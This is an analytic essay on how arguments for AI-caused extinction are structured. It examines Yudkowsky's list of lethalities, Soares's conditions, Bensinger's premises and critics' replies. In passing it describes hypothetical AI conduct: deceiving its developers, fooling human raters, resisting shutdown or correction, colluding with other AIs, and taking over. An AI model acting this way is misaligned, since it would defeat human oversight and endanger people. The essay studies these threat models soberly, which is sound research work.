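| 7 | No AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. | Nothing above, but it matters only if item 6 is true |
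| 10 | Good behavior learned in safe training has to carry over to dangerous situations. | Nothing above, but it kills people only if someone runs a dangerous AI, as items 6 and 7 require |

A reader who rejects item 4 can therefore accept much of the rest and still expect to survive. If governments could stop everyone from building stronger AI, nobody would need a pivotal act, and item 10 would be a good reason for the ban. Yudkowsky answers that an agreement among powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in chips and software stops worldwide.

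Other items share a cause. In item 22, Yudkowsky says that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence works, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes, as he also does in item 21, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment will. The same core would also support the red-car argument he had used with Ngo (item 8), and it is why he expects that getting an AI to accept being shut down will be so hard. He compares this task to training a system on arithmetic until it has grasped the subject, and then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case.

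This part of the list is the most like the flooded car. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of separate skills, all these items lose support at once, though any of them could still be true for some other reason. This part is also the closest the list comes to a single theory, but Yudkowsky does not describe the list as one integrated model, and some items have little to do with the core. For example, an AI can earn high ratings by fooling the people who give them (item 18), however its intelligence works.

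Yudkowsky says that items 10 and 16 are each enough to defeat many naive proposals. (In item 16, he says that even thorough training on an exact goal does not produce an AI that keeps pursuing that goal in new situations.) This does not mean that either is enough to kill everyone. A proposal fails if any one danger defeats it, but humanity dies only if every proposal fails and there is no way to survive without one.

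In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) similarly writes that "Alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive." He thinks the hopes have an advantage because people trying to solve alignment certainly exist, whereas an AI trying to cause trouble will exist only if those people have already failed at much of the job. He also says that a flaw in one version of a line of research isn't enough to justify pessimism about the whole line, since future researchers will get to choose the details.

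Some pessimists themselves present the case as a chain. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes the "Doom Train" of Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. The Doom Train is a list of 11 claims, and anyone who doesn't expect doom has to accept at least one of them. Each claim contradicts the case for doom, so the case is a chain with 11 links, and people who expect doom have to reject all 11 claims.

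### What readers accepted and rejected

If the items were separate, readers should be able to accept some and reject others, and their answer to one should be little help in predicting the rest. Several people responded to the list item by item, and their answers provide a rough test.

The largest set comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where eight members of the alignment team gave their opinions in August 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists nine items that they mostly accepted, four that they mostly rejected and 16 that divided them. The nine include the claims that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (item 2) and that training does not reliably produce the intended goal (item 16). The four include the claims that a world likely to survive would have a plan by now (item 42) and that a pivotal act is needed (item 6), at least if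 that means a sudden move by a few people.

The 16 disputed items seem to overlap. The team traced them to seven cruxes, such as how powerful an AI has to be to save the world and whether AI will improve smoothly. Four of the items (4, 5, 7 and 9) are about whether people can get by without running a dangerous AI. Respondents often noted links between items in their comments. One accepted item 5 "assuming #4", another accepted item 9 only if item 5 was true, and a third thought item 11 was an instance of item 7. One respondent pointed out that item 4 can also depend on item 5. Weak AI might help people cooperate, so someone who rejects item 5 has a new reason to doubt item 4.

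The survey's organizers noticed that people often agreed with an item as stated but not with what it was supposed to imply about the risk, and a single rating couldn't record both. For example, item 23 says that reasoning about consequences works against corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The team mostly agreed, but some members who accepted that such an AI would resist people thought developers could avoid building one that reasons so purely about consequences. A year or so later, one of the organizers wrote that the best language models seemed surprisingly free of such reasoning for their level of ability, and hoped somebody would repeat the survey with two ratings for each item.

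Lawsen (2022), in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, answered the first 36 items alone and stressed that he was not an alignment researcher. He called item 9 "just a restatement of 7". He agreed outright with many items and gave others a probability above 50% but well below Yudkowsky's. He said that when he told pessimists this, they usually gave him more reasons to be above 50%, none of which raised his estimate.

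If a reader half-agrees with each item and the items are independent, doom is unlikely if it requires every item to be true, but nearly certain if any one item is enough. A reader could therefore rate every item carefully and still not know whether to expect doom.

Other critics attacked assumptions behind several items. Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objected to how Yudkowsky writes about loss functions, the scores that training tries to improve. Turner thinks a loss function is a chisel that shapes how an AI thinks, not a statement of what developers want. An AI shaped this way need not care about its score, so it matters less that a perfect score would be a terrible goal. He also argues that how a person's values grow out of the brain's reward system is better evidence about AI than how evolution produced people. In his notes, he applies these two objections to items 16, 18,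 19 and 21, so if he is right, all four become weaker together.

Yudkowsky had treated some of these difficulties as separate. In a comment that Turner quotes, he said that a loss function that captured exactly what we want would make alignment easier, but still not easy, because training on it wouldn't produce an AI that wants the same thing. Bensinger also defended the items one by one. He told a reader that he thought Yudkowsky would answer that the details matter, and that many civilizations would write such a list and die "just because they left off one item". A year later, giving his own ten reasons for MIRI, he said that the 2022 list had emphasized particular technical problems over the basics.

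Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which Yudkowsky considers the source of nearly all the danger. He disagrees that they can't learn much from experiments before then, and complains that Yudkowsky doesn't keep the two claims separate. He has a similar complaint about whether AI systems could check one another. Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the systems would cooperate against us and that developers couldn't train them to expose one another's mistakes. Christiano calls this "a conjunction that fails if either step fails".

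Christiano also denies that some of the dangers add to one another. In item 13, Yudkowsky argues that many problems will appear only once an AI can deceive its makers. Christiano replies that if developers fail to solve deception, that failure kills them and the later problems make no difference. If they do solve it, they can then see and study the other problems. He therefore thinks that deception hiding other problems hardly changes the overall chance of success. This seems right as long as solving deception lets developers study the rest safely, which Yudkowsky would doubt.

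Christiano's own objections are not very separate either. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces them mainly to three sources: how fast AI will improve, whether methods like today's can produce alignment, and what kinds of argument people should listen to. If a common source is a reason not to count Yudkowsky's 43 items as separate arguments, the same reasoning applies to counting Christiano's 27 disagreements as separate refutations.

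The latest attempt, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, appeared in April 2026 and led to more disputes about what the items mean. Item 12 says that a very intelligent AI is in a drastically different situation from a less intelligent one. The reviewer called this true but misleading, because the methods that aligned GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only had to get from each model to the next. A commenter answered that small steps are little comfort if each one makes a possible opponent more intelligent and that opponent can strike before you have updated your defenses.

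In item 19, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world instead of its own sense data and rewards. The reviewer's objection to this went badly enough that they decided to remove it. But one defender had restated the item as two claims, that we don't know what today's models want and that we have no reliable way to choose it. Another commenter pointed out that these were items 25 and 17. This commenter thought item 19 was supposed to add a further difficulty, and that this part was false. The defender had argued for the other two items instead of item 19. This is reasonable if all three items express one worry, but then they should count as one reason for pessimism instead of three.

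### What Soares thinks has to go right

Even after reading the list, people kept telling Soares that MIRI's view sounded like a long series of unlikely events, all needed to reach an outcome as specific as extinction. Soares replied in July 2022 with *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He repeated his view that survival, not ruin, is the narrow target, and put the chance that misaligned AI causes ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%, not counting deliberate misuse of AI.

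He sorts about fifteen things that have to go right under three headings. The first is the state of the world. Some strategy for preventing disaster with AI has to exist, and a leading organization has to accept it and have time to carry it out. The second is the research. People have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The third is the organization, which has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

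Soares calls this a toy model and says his real models "are more subtle, take into account more factors, and are less articulate", so refuting the toy version does not refute his view. But he says that his real models also require many things to go right, and he defends the toy version in enough detail for others to test it. He admits that some conditions can replace others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He also mentions that people could bypass the whole list by running detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. Carlsmith had criticized an earlier, three-condition version for leaving out other routes to survival, and this version handles that criticism better.

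One commenter noticed a missing premise, because Soares never said that an early rogue AI would defeat us. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected anyone for doing science, most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and a program needed about three days of practice to surpass 2,500 years of human thought about Go. These are reasons to expect AI to outthink us, but the commenter could accept them and still ask whether outthinking us is enough to defeat us.

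Soares also raised the objection that his own argument, after he had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, might commit "the dual fallacy" by multiplying low chances of success that are not independent. He agreed that they are correlated, mainly "through the fact that the world is derpy", meaning generally incompetent. If humanity solves one of these problems, it is more likely to solve the others. So no matter how many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

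Soares gives critics what they had been asking for by naming the single belief that could bring his whole argument "crashing down", which is whether humanity will quickly become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He doubts it will, mostly because of how the American government handled the coronavirus. A critic replied that the Department of Defense would probably deal with threats from AI, and that it seems much more competent.

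Soares's number requires a lot of confidence that humanity will stay incompetent. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent humanity would have a 70% chance of surviving and an incompetent one 1%. To keep the chance of survival below 10%, he would have to put the chance of competence below 13%. The fifteen conditions help him argue that an incompetent humanity would fail, but they can't show that humanity will stay incompetent.

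### Lists that make disaster look too likely

A forecaster who wants a high probability of doom can commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by slightly overestimating the probability of each of many separate dangers. One writer who described this error remarked that people rarely do the calculation and just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody sees the overestimates.

Another critic applied this to the claim that many things change when AI becomes too powerful to correct. Suppose there are two dozen changes, and alignment has a 95% chance of surviving each one. If the changes are unrelated, its chance of surviving all of them is 29%. To raise that to 90%, we would have to put each chance at 99.6%, which sounds reckless. The critic suspected that people reach a low number for the same reason that Silver did with Trump.

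The critic's counterexample was image generators, which can now draw hands and birds and choose colors that go well together. Someone could once have argued that a program would have to learn all of these things, and that nobody gets so many different things right. But the problems were related, so dividing the task into parts made success look much less likely than it was.

A commenter replied that developers did not get image generators right on the first try. The early ones were terrible, but bad pictures did little harm, so developers could keep improving them. This is a good defense of Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger comes from having only one try, but it doesn't answer the objection about multiplying. Even with one try, problems that share a solution are easier to solve together than they look when listed separately.

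How a team solved its earlier problems may show which way the correlation runs. Another commenter suggested that if developers notice and fix each problem only after it occurs, we should expect the next one to surprise them too. If they have prevented every problem in advance, or if the system doesn't produce any, we can be somewhat more hopeful about the dangerous ones.

### Three obstacles

An example shows how much depends on the correlation. Its numbers are invented, and none of these writers has proposed them. Humanity faces three obstacles, each with a 70% chance of killing everyone. If they are independent, the chance of surviving all three is

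0.3³ = 2.7%.

Now suppose that the obstacles have a common factor, which is whether alignment is hard or easy. There is a 60% chance that it is hard, in which case each obstacle is 95% lethal. If it is easy, each is 32.5% lethal. Taken alone, every obstacle is still 70% lethal, because

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 70%.

But the chance of surviving all three is

0.6 × 0.05³ + 0.4 × 0.675³ = 12%,

more than four times as high as before. Nearly all of it comes from the worlds where alignment is easy. In the hard worlds, humanity usually fails at several obstacles, but it can only die once.

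The difference grows as the list gets longer. In the last row of this table, the obstacles are so closely related that humanity survives either all of them or none.

| How the obstacles are related | Chance of surviving three | Chance of surviving ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| Partly, as in the example | 12% | 0.8% |
| Completely | 30% | 30% |

The common factor also means that getting past one obstacle raises the chance of getting past the others. If humanity gets past the first, the chance that alignment is easy rises from 40% to 90%, and the chance of surviving the other two is 41%, compared with 9% if the obstacles were independent.

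Describing a list of dangers as "one model" therefore conflicts with describing it as "many separate ways to fail". If the items follow from one model, each adds little to the case for doom. If they are separate, the list can add up to near-certainty, but each item needs its own evidence, and a critic can fairly judge them one at a time.

A pessimist's best reply is that the confidence comes from the model, not from the number of items. If the chance that alignment is hard is 95% instead of 60%, the chance of survival in the example falls to about 1.5%, even with the common factor. The list then serves to show that if alignment is hard, no single fix would save us, because other obstacles would remain. On this reading, the two descriptions are compatible, because the pessimist has one reason to think alignment is hard and the list describes the many ways we could die if it is.

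This reply is consistent, but it makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on the 95%. It also means that if humanity got past the first obstacle, the pessimist would have to raise the chance that alignment is easy from 5% to 42%. A pessimist can answer that the real obstacles come later and that nobody has passed one yet, but then has to say in advance what would count as passing one.

A further difficulty is that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on different common factors. Yudkowsky's item 22 is about the nature of intelligence, while Soares's single variable is human competence. These are separate facts about the world, as Carlsmith had argued in 2021. The case largely needs both, since a competent humanity might stop in time even if alignment is hard, and Soares himself says that a good enough technical solution could make up for failures of coordination. If ruin does require both and the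 two are unrelated, someone who forecasts ruin at 90% must be about 95% sure of each.

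## Chalmers's request for premises and Bensinger's answer

In April 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason across all fields at least as well as capable people. Yudkowsky had already published his 43 items and Soares his fifteen conditions, but neither had turned his list into an argument that a philosopher could check line by line.

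Chalmers had written that kind of argument himself. In *The Singularity*, he argued that machines will far surpass human intelligence, using separate premises for AI reaching the human level, going beyond it, and then going far beyond it. A symposium on the argument drew 26 contributions, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he mainly answered those that engaged with the argument in detail.

According to Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #8*, Yudkowsky replied to the request by saying, "Everyone comes in with a different personal set of objections they want answered". He had given a similar reason in 2021 for asking people not to summarize his main idea. Another participant disagreed, saying that newcomers all have the same objection, that the pessimists are just asserting doom out of nowhere. Bensinger said that the real reason people expect ruin is a "probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence",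 not a crisp deductive argument. Chalmers answered that he would "totally settle for a complex probabilistic argument", though he worried that the weights would vary too much.

Chalmers kept asking for more structure. Yudkowsky pointed him to lists, and Chalmers saw "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning". He eventually suggested a formulation of his own. Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two had partly talked past each other.

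Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares the pessimists' conclusion, called their reasons for not having a standard explanation "excuses", but he also described why they hesitate. People demand an example of how AI could kill everyone, treat it as a prediction, and stop worrying once they doubt one of its steps. Yudkowsky had recently written that the argument is never about one special path to ruin, because ordinary paths all lead there. That is a good reason not to rest the case on a single story, but it doesn't justify withholding premises, since a premise such as "most goals give an AI a reason to take resources from people" covers many stories at once.

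### The list Yudkowsky gave Caplan

Yudkowsky had in fact written a list of premises seven years earlier, and Bensinger recommended it to Chalmers as a place to start. The economist Bryan Caplan had asked why this disaster should worry anyone more than others he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky (2016), in *So Far*, asked in return which of four statements Caplan denied:

1. An intelligent AI can have almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
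2. An AI with no hatred of people may still harm them, because it can use their atoms and resources for something else.
3. AI may improve very rapidly, end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

He added four reasons why the problem is hard. One is that an AI with the wrong goal may search for flaws in its makers' safeguards, so the makers need to think like cryptographers, who assume that a clever opponent will attack their codes.

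In his own *So Far*, Caplan (2016) accepted the first statement, that AIs are not automatically nice, and the second. He rejected the third because he thought Hanson had won the 2008 debate about rapid self-improvement. He rejected the fourth, saying that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed a stronger first premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He believed this premise only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky then offered him three possible reasons for not being worried and asked which was his.

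The list worked well here because it revealed a disagreement about speed and a gap that Caplan saw between the premises and the conclusion. A commenter noticed that the second statement, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that people could build dangerous AIs by accident, without help from governments.

Yudkowsky wrote this list in March 2016, the same month as his essay against reasoning in stages. The two are compatible because he asked Caplan to find a false statement, not to multiply probabilities. Another of Caplan's readers did multiply them, giving each of the four statements a 50% chance and concluding that the chance of a problem was only about 6%. A third commenter denied that real AIs would pursue fixed goals, which would make the first and second statements irrelevant because both depend on that assumption.

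### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, wrote a fuller version for Chalmers. He published it without waiting for his colleagues' approval and said that Yudkowsky and Soares might not endorse it. It is about AGI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as human scientists. In plainer words, the premises are:

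1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such an AGI will want to kill everyone if it understands its situation, is able to do it, and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without breakthroughs in alignment, it won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make these systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
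4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, and the first three premises are true, early AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger concludes that early AGI will very likely kill everyone. He defines "early" as within five years of a developer correctly realizing that it could build a working system within a year.

The argument is valid. Under the second premise, the AI has no reason to spare us, and under the third, it has the understanding and the power to kill us. Under the first, such an AI will want to kill us. All of this assumes no breakthroughs, which is the fifth premise. But the argument relies heavily on the fourth premise, which is simply that the others lead to the conclusion. Bensinger called that premise "fairly obvious at a glance".

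Bensinger calls each of the first three premises a "strong default", and he considered the objection that someone might grant all three but deny that together they are strong enough to make ruin very likely. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three hold 73% of the time. He said he could answer by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by defining "strong default" as strong enough to make the fourth premise true. That definition would protect the fourth premise, but a skeptic would then doubt the first three instead.

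The fifth premise has the opposite problem, since by Bensinger's own account it is much stronger than the conclusion needs. Researchers might make a breakthrough that isn't enough to save us. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no breakthrough, and that a breakthrough would be enough only one time in three. The chance that nothing saves us is then

0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 90%.

Multiplying by 70% would give too low a probability of ruin. The premise also isn't a crux, because someone could expect a breakthrough and still expect ruin.

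Other readers disputed where one premise ends and the next begins. One pointed out that the third premise combines two abilities, and that an AI could understand its situation long before it could kill everyone. The same reader objected that an AI has no reason to kill people while it needs them to run the industries that keep it working. The objection is to the first premise, about what the AI wants, but it depends on what the AI can do, which the third premise covers. Bensinger could answer by counting survival without human help as part of being "able" to kill everyone.

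Writing the argument out also showed which parts of MIRI's case were poorly documented. Bensinger divided the first three premises into ten smaller claims and collected sources for them. He put 26 of the 43 items on the list of lethalities under one claim, that developers won't be able to give early AGI even the few goals it needs to be safe. But he knew of no good source that fully captured MIRI's reasons for expecting AGI to pursue goals by default, and he didn't think MIRI had gathered its reasons for the fifth premise in one place.

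### One argument under several premises

Bensinger warned that many of his arguments support more than one premise, "so there's some arbitrariness in where I mention these". For example, under the first premise he discusses how developers might try to stop an AI from seeking power by making it mild, meaning that it doesn't try very hard to achieve its goals. He expects this to fail because a seemingly mild AI may prefer to turn itself into something less mild. Developers could try to make the AI want to stay mild, but then they have to give it a particular value, which is the problem in the second premise.

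The claim that AI will improve rapidly supports even more of the premises. Bensinger cites it under the second premise as a reason to expect many of an AI's safeguards to break at the same time, and under the third as a reason to expect early systems to be powerful enough to kill everyone. He also says it is possibly the main reason MIRI is more pessimistic than others about governments responding well, a point that belongs under the fifth premise.

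Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid improvement has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, these three premises are each 95% likely, and if it doesn't, each is 50% likely. Each one is then 72.5% likely overall, and the chance that all three are true is 49%. Now suppose a critic proves that improvement will be slow. Each premise falls to 50%, and the chance of all three falls to 12.5%. But a reader who had filed the argument only under the third premise might lower that one and leave the others alone, which gives

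0.5 × 0.725 × 0.725 = 26%,

about twice the right answer. The pessimists usually complain that splitting their case makes it look weaker than it is. In this example splitting it makes the case look stronger, because the reader misses two thirds of what the critic has refuted.

### Deductive arguments and cumulative cases

In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In a cumulative case, several pieces of evidence each make the conclusion more likely, and together they may make it probable even if none does alone. Much of the literature on cumulative cases is about whether God exists. According to Czobel's outline of the philosopher Richard Swinburne's book, Swinburne thought deductive arguments were useless on that question because people dispute the premises, so he turned to inductive ones. *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For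 Theism* (exapologist, 2007) describes his two kinds of inductive argument. A C-inductive argument raises the probability of its conclusion, while a P-inductive argument makes the conclusion more likely than not. Several C-inductive arguments can add up to a P-inductive one.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim H is true divided by the probability that it is false. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the odds of H afterward are

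the odds of H before × P(E₁ given H) / P(E₁ given not H) × P(E₂ given H and E₁) / P(E₂ given not H and E₁).

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis H a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns three unrelated facts, each three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. No single fact was enough, and if one were mistaken, the other two would still leave H at 69%. A case like this can be good without canonical premises, so Bensinger was entitled to say that his reasons don't form a deductive argument.

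However, the result depends on the weights. Someone who accepts the same three facts but thinks each is only one and a half times as likely if H is true as if it is false will put the probability of H at 46%. The two people accept the same evidence but disagree about whether H is probable, and they can find out why only by comparing weights, which is what Chalmers was worried about. Monergism's *Cumulative Case* defends a looser kind of cumulative case, modeled on law, history and literature, that doesn't claim to be a strict argument about probability. Bensinger can't rely on this kind, because he called his reasons a probabilistic update and drew a conclusion about what is very likely.

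Bensinger gave hardly any weights, saying that they differ from person to person and are hard to draw out accurately. But he wrote that the argument rests mostly on how difficult and strange the alignment and deployment problems are, rather than on strong claims about society. A year earlier, Soares had said that his whole argument would fail if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI. The two worked at the same institute and expected the same outcome but apparently disagreed about what it depends on.

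Giving weights takes work and may produce a less exciting conclusion. Swinburne used the probability calculus to make his case in a 1979 book. Gutenson (1997), in *What Swinburne Should Have Concluded*, thought most readers found the book rigorous but its conclusion "disappointingly bland".

The evidence has to be judged together because the weight of E₂ in the formula is its weight for someone who already knows E₁. *Evidential Argument Structure* (2014), a set of notes on cumulative cases, points out that even if each fact favors a hypothesis, all of them together may not. If the second and third facts in the example partly repeat the first, their weights might be 1.5 and 1.2 instead of 3 each, and the final probability would be 57% instead of 87%.

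Overlap matters even more when the claimed weights are large. Blais discusses a case for the resurrection of Jesus that uses 15 pieces of evidence, each a thousand times as likely if the resurrection happened. If they are independent, their combined weight is 10⁴⁵. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single error produced all 15 without a resurrection, the combined weight is at most a million.

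The same limit applies to MIRI's evidence. Bensinger quotes Soares as saying that he thinks alignment is difficult mainly because of his experience working on it. Another of Bensinger's reasons is that MIRI tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people shut it down. Suppose that if alignment were easy, there would be a 10% chance that MIRI's way of working would make it look this hard. Everything MIRI learned that way can raise the odds that alignment is hard by at most a factor of ten, however many separate failures there were. Someone who started out 20% confident that alignment is hard could therefore become at most 71% confident. Evidence from researchers who work differently could raise that further.

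Philosophers of religion have also argued about stages. Alvin Plantinga argued that a historical case for Christianity loses probability with each further claim it has to establish, which he called the principle of dwindling probabilities. Thomas Crisp later revived a similar argument about the resurrection. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replied that Crisp was trying to judge a concrete argument without looking at its particular evidence, and that the same reasoning would be absurd if applied to what we know about other people. This resembles the best version of Yudkowsky's complaint about stages. If he says that the particular evidence supports his conclusion, he too has to produce that evidence and explain how strong it is.

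### A version for analytic philosophers

Five days after Bensinger's post, Erhardt published a version of the argument in 16 numbered steps. It describes an AI's goals as a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. In the central steps, Erhardt argues that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, because resources are limited and whatever an AI uses for its own goal is not available for ours. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small adjustments. Erhardt calls this an unreliable way to choose a utility function and, like MIRI, compares it with natural selection. Erhardt concludes that the AI will most likely end up with a hostile utility function.

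This argument has an easily seen weakness in the step from "most utility functions are hostile" to "an unreliable process will probably pick a hostile one." That would follow if the process picked at random, but an unreliable process can still favor functions near the intended one. A poor darts player rarely hits the bull's-eye but hits the board much more often than someone throwing blindfolded. To complete the argument, Erhardt would have to show that gradient descent misses the intended function by enough to be dangerous. Erhardt admitted that not every step is deductively valid and asked readers for improvements.

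Erhardt's argument leaves out part of Bensinger's case. It ends with an AI that is hostile to human values, and doesn't cover how soon that AI could defeat us or whether anyone could stop it in time. It also requires the AI to have a utility function. Bensinger deliberately requires less. He thinks an AI only has to steer toward outcomes to be dangerous, and doesn't need a single goal, a stable goal, or a separate part of its mind that contains the goal. Showing that real AI systems don't have utility functions therefore refutes Erhardt's version but not Bensinger's, and pessimists can fairly complain when a critic treats Erhardt's version as the whole case.

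The two versions also use evolution differently. Erhardt's argument requires gradient descent to be similar to natural selection. Bensinger, in arguing that AIs won't share our values by default, quotes the claim that misaligned AI will develop in a way "very unlike" the evolution of living things. For example, evolved creatures often had to live in societies, which may have led some of them to care about others. Both claims could be true, because the two processes may be equally unreliable but fail in different ways. But a reader of only one version won't realize that the processes have to be similar in one respect and different in another.

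### Pillars of the worldview

In 2025, a LessWrong user who accepts the pessimistic view responded to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares with *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, named after the initials of the book's title. The user asked what would probably have been wrong with the view if AI went well without major changes to how people are building it, and named three "pillars" that could serve as cruxes:

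- General intelligence transfers well, so a general system tends to beat specialized ones even in their own fields.
- Reality is full of side-channels, meaning that a clever enough opponent will find a route nobody thought to block.
- "The Gods are Weak", meaning that with big enough computers we can soon outdo natural selection at almost everything.

The user thought all three were correct but had doubts about two of them. The best solution to a particular task may be a messy one that exploits quirks of that task and is useless elsewhere, so general systems might have less of an advantage. Evolution also still seems far ahead of us at making sturdy, flexible things that grow instead of decaying. The user found the claim that we can beat evolution highly questionable in theory but holding up surprisingly well in practice.

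This is a good way to find a crux in a view whose parts are closely connected. Someone who believes every premise may be unable to say which one is false, but can still say which one they would suspect first if the prediction failed. Yudkowsky had done the same at the end of his reply to Caplan. He wrote that if AGI did not destroy everything, at least one of these must be true: people began to act very differently, he was wrong that AIs aren't automatically moral, alignment was far easier than it looked, methods for making weaker systems safe worked surprisingly well on superhuman ones, or something else surprising happened.

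The pillars are also closer to common factors than Bensinger's premises are. If general intelligence didn't transfer well, we would have less reason to expect one system to pull far ahead, and more reason to think specialized AI could defend us. Carlsmith suggested in 2021 that a common factor should be made a separate premise, and the pillars come close to this. They still overlap, since the user gives the first two as separate reasons why an AI specialized in nanotechnology couldn't stop a rogue AI's swarm of tiny robots.

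Commenters proposed other cruxes. One doubted that people need the ability to give an AI any goal they like. This commenter thought it might be enough to choose from a small set of goals that are both desirable and easier to instill, and added that a general ability would also let a defense department give an AI the department's goals. Another commenter would not have picked the same three pillars, and wrote out a chain of premises that must all be highly probable for extinction to be highly probable. This commenter thought the weakest premises were the ones about motivation: that the AI will have goals, that they will be misaligned, and that people won't be able to correct them gradually.

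None of the pillars is about motivation. The user had set aside the idea that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, because most people on LessWrong already accept it. The pillars therefore help someone who shares the view look for a mistake in it, but they leave out the premises this commenter doubted most. They also leave out the premise about long-term goals, where the reviewer in The Argument thought most of the intelligent disagreement lay.

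## Refusing numbers, and an experiment that looked for cruxes

Yudkowsky warned against inventing numbers in his July 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, long before Bensinger held back most of the weights Chalmers wanted. He accepted that good reasoning has to obey the laws of probability, but thought people often do better without putting figures on their uncertainty. A baseball player, for example, catches a ball by watching it, not by working out the odds of each place it might land. "Numbers should come from numbers," Yudkowsky wrote, and he advised against turning a vague feeling into a number and then calculating with it as if someone had measured it.

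His example was an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. A conference speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety papers contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky objected to the numbers, though not to saying that the papers might be wrong. He thought the numbers lent authority to a shaky argument and suggested that another physics paper could lower the risk. No paper could do that, since the speaker could raise the same doubt about it.

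He did think the exercise could reveal inconsistencies, and he had found one in his own views. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the collider did. But he didn't think he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the inconsistency alone, since changing one answer to match the other wouldn't make either more accurate.

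Yudkowsky also avoided giving a precise number in his 2021 debate with Ngo, saying only that the chance of being saved by a "miracle" was below 10%. He said numbers weren't especially helpful there and that he probably wouldn't publish one if he had it. He thought the chance was so low mostly because people seem unprepared to take advantage of a good surprise, not because good surprises are so rare. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible chance. After this exchange, he said he was significantly less confident about how much he and Yudkowsky disagreed, at least about how AI thinks. The rough bound and the reason for it had helped him, even though Yudkowsky hadn't calculated the bound.

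Yudkowsky also avoids naming a year for AGI. In a December 2021 critique of the report that estimated the date by comparing computers with brains, he wrote that naming years harms people's thinking. He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and he worried about how such dates affect people's mental health. But he conceded that his behavior suggested a median well before 2050.

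### Three complaints about "p(doom)"

People in the field call a person's probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". People who dislike being asked for their p(doom) may think that any number they gave would be made up, would mislead the public, or would imply a structure that their belief doesn't have.

A bound or a range partly answers the complaint that the number is made up. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, goes further and argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance, not randomness. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three other sides might have one, you can be sure of at least a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET recommends mathematical methods that report the lower figure ("Belief") and the upper figure ("Plausibility") separately. These methods suit someone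 who doesn't know what to think about AI. They help MIRI less, because a claim that doom is at least 90% likely puts the lower figure at 90% or more, which leaves little room for ignorance.

The worry is that a number will mislead the public, because people remember it and forget its conditions. MIRI's estimate of extinction, for example, assumes that governments don't step in soon. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), defended numbers in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on AI risk, for example, are assuming that the risk is large enough to matter. Published estimates, even if wrong, give everyone a starting point.

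The complaint about structure is a much stronger objection to a list of stages than to a single overall probability. A single probability requires a clear definition of the outcome, but not an account of how the reasons for expecting that outcome fit together. Someone can therefore reject Carlsmith's six premises and still estimate the probability of disaster. One contribution to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that the difference between "extremely high" and "medium-sized" risk matters mostly because it suggests that people have different background models.

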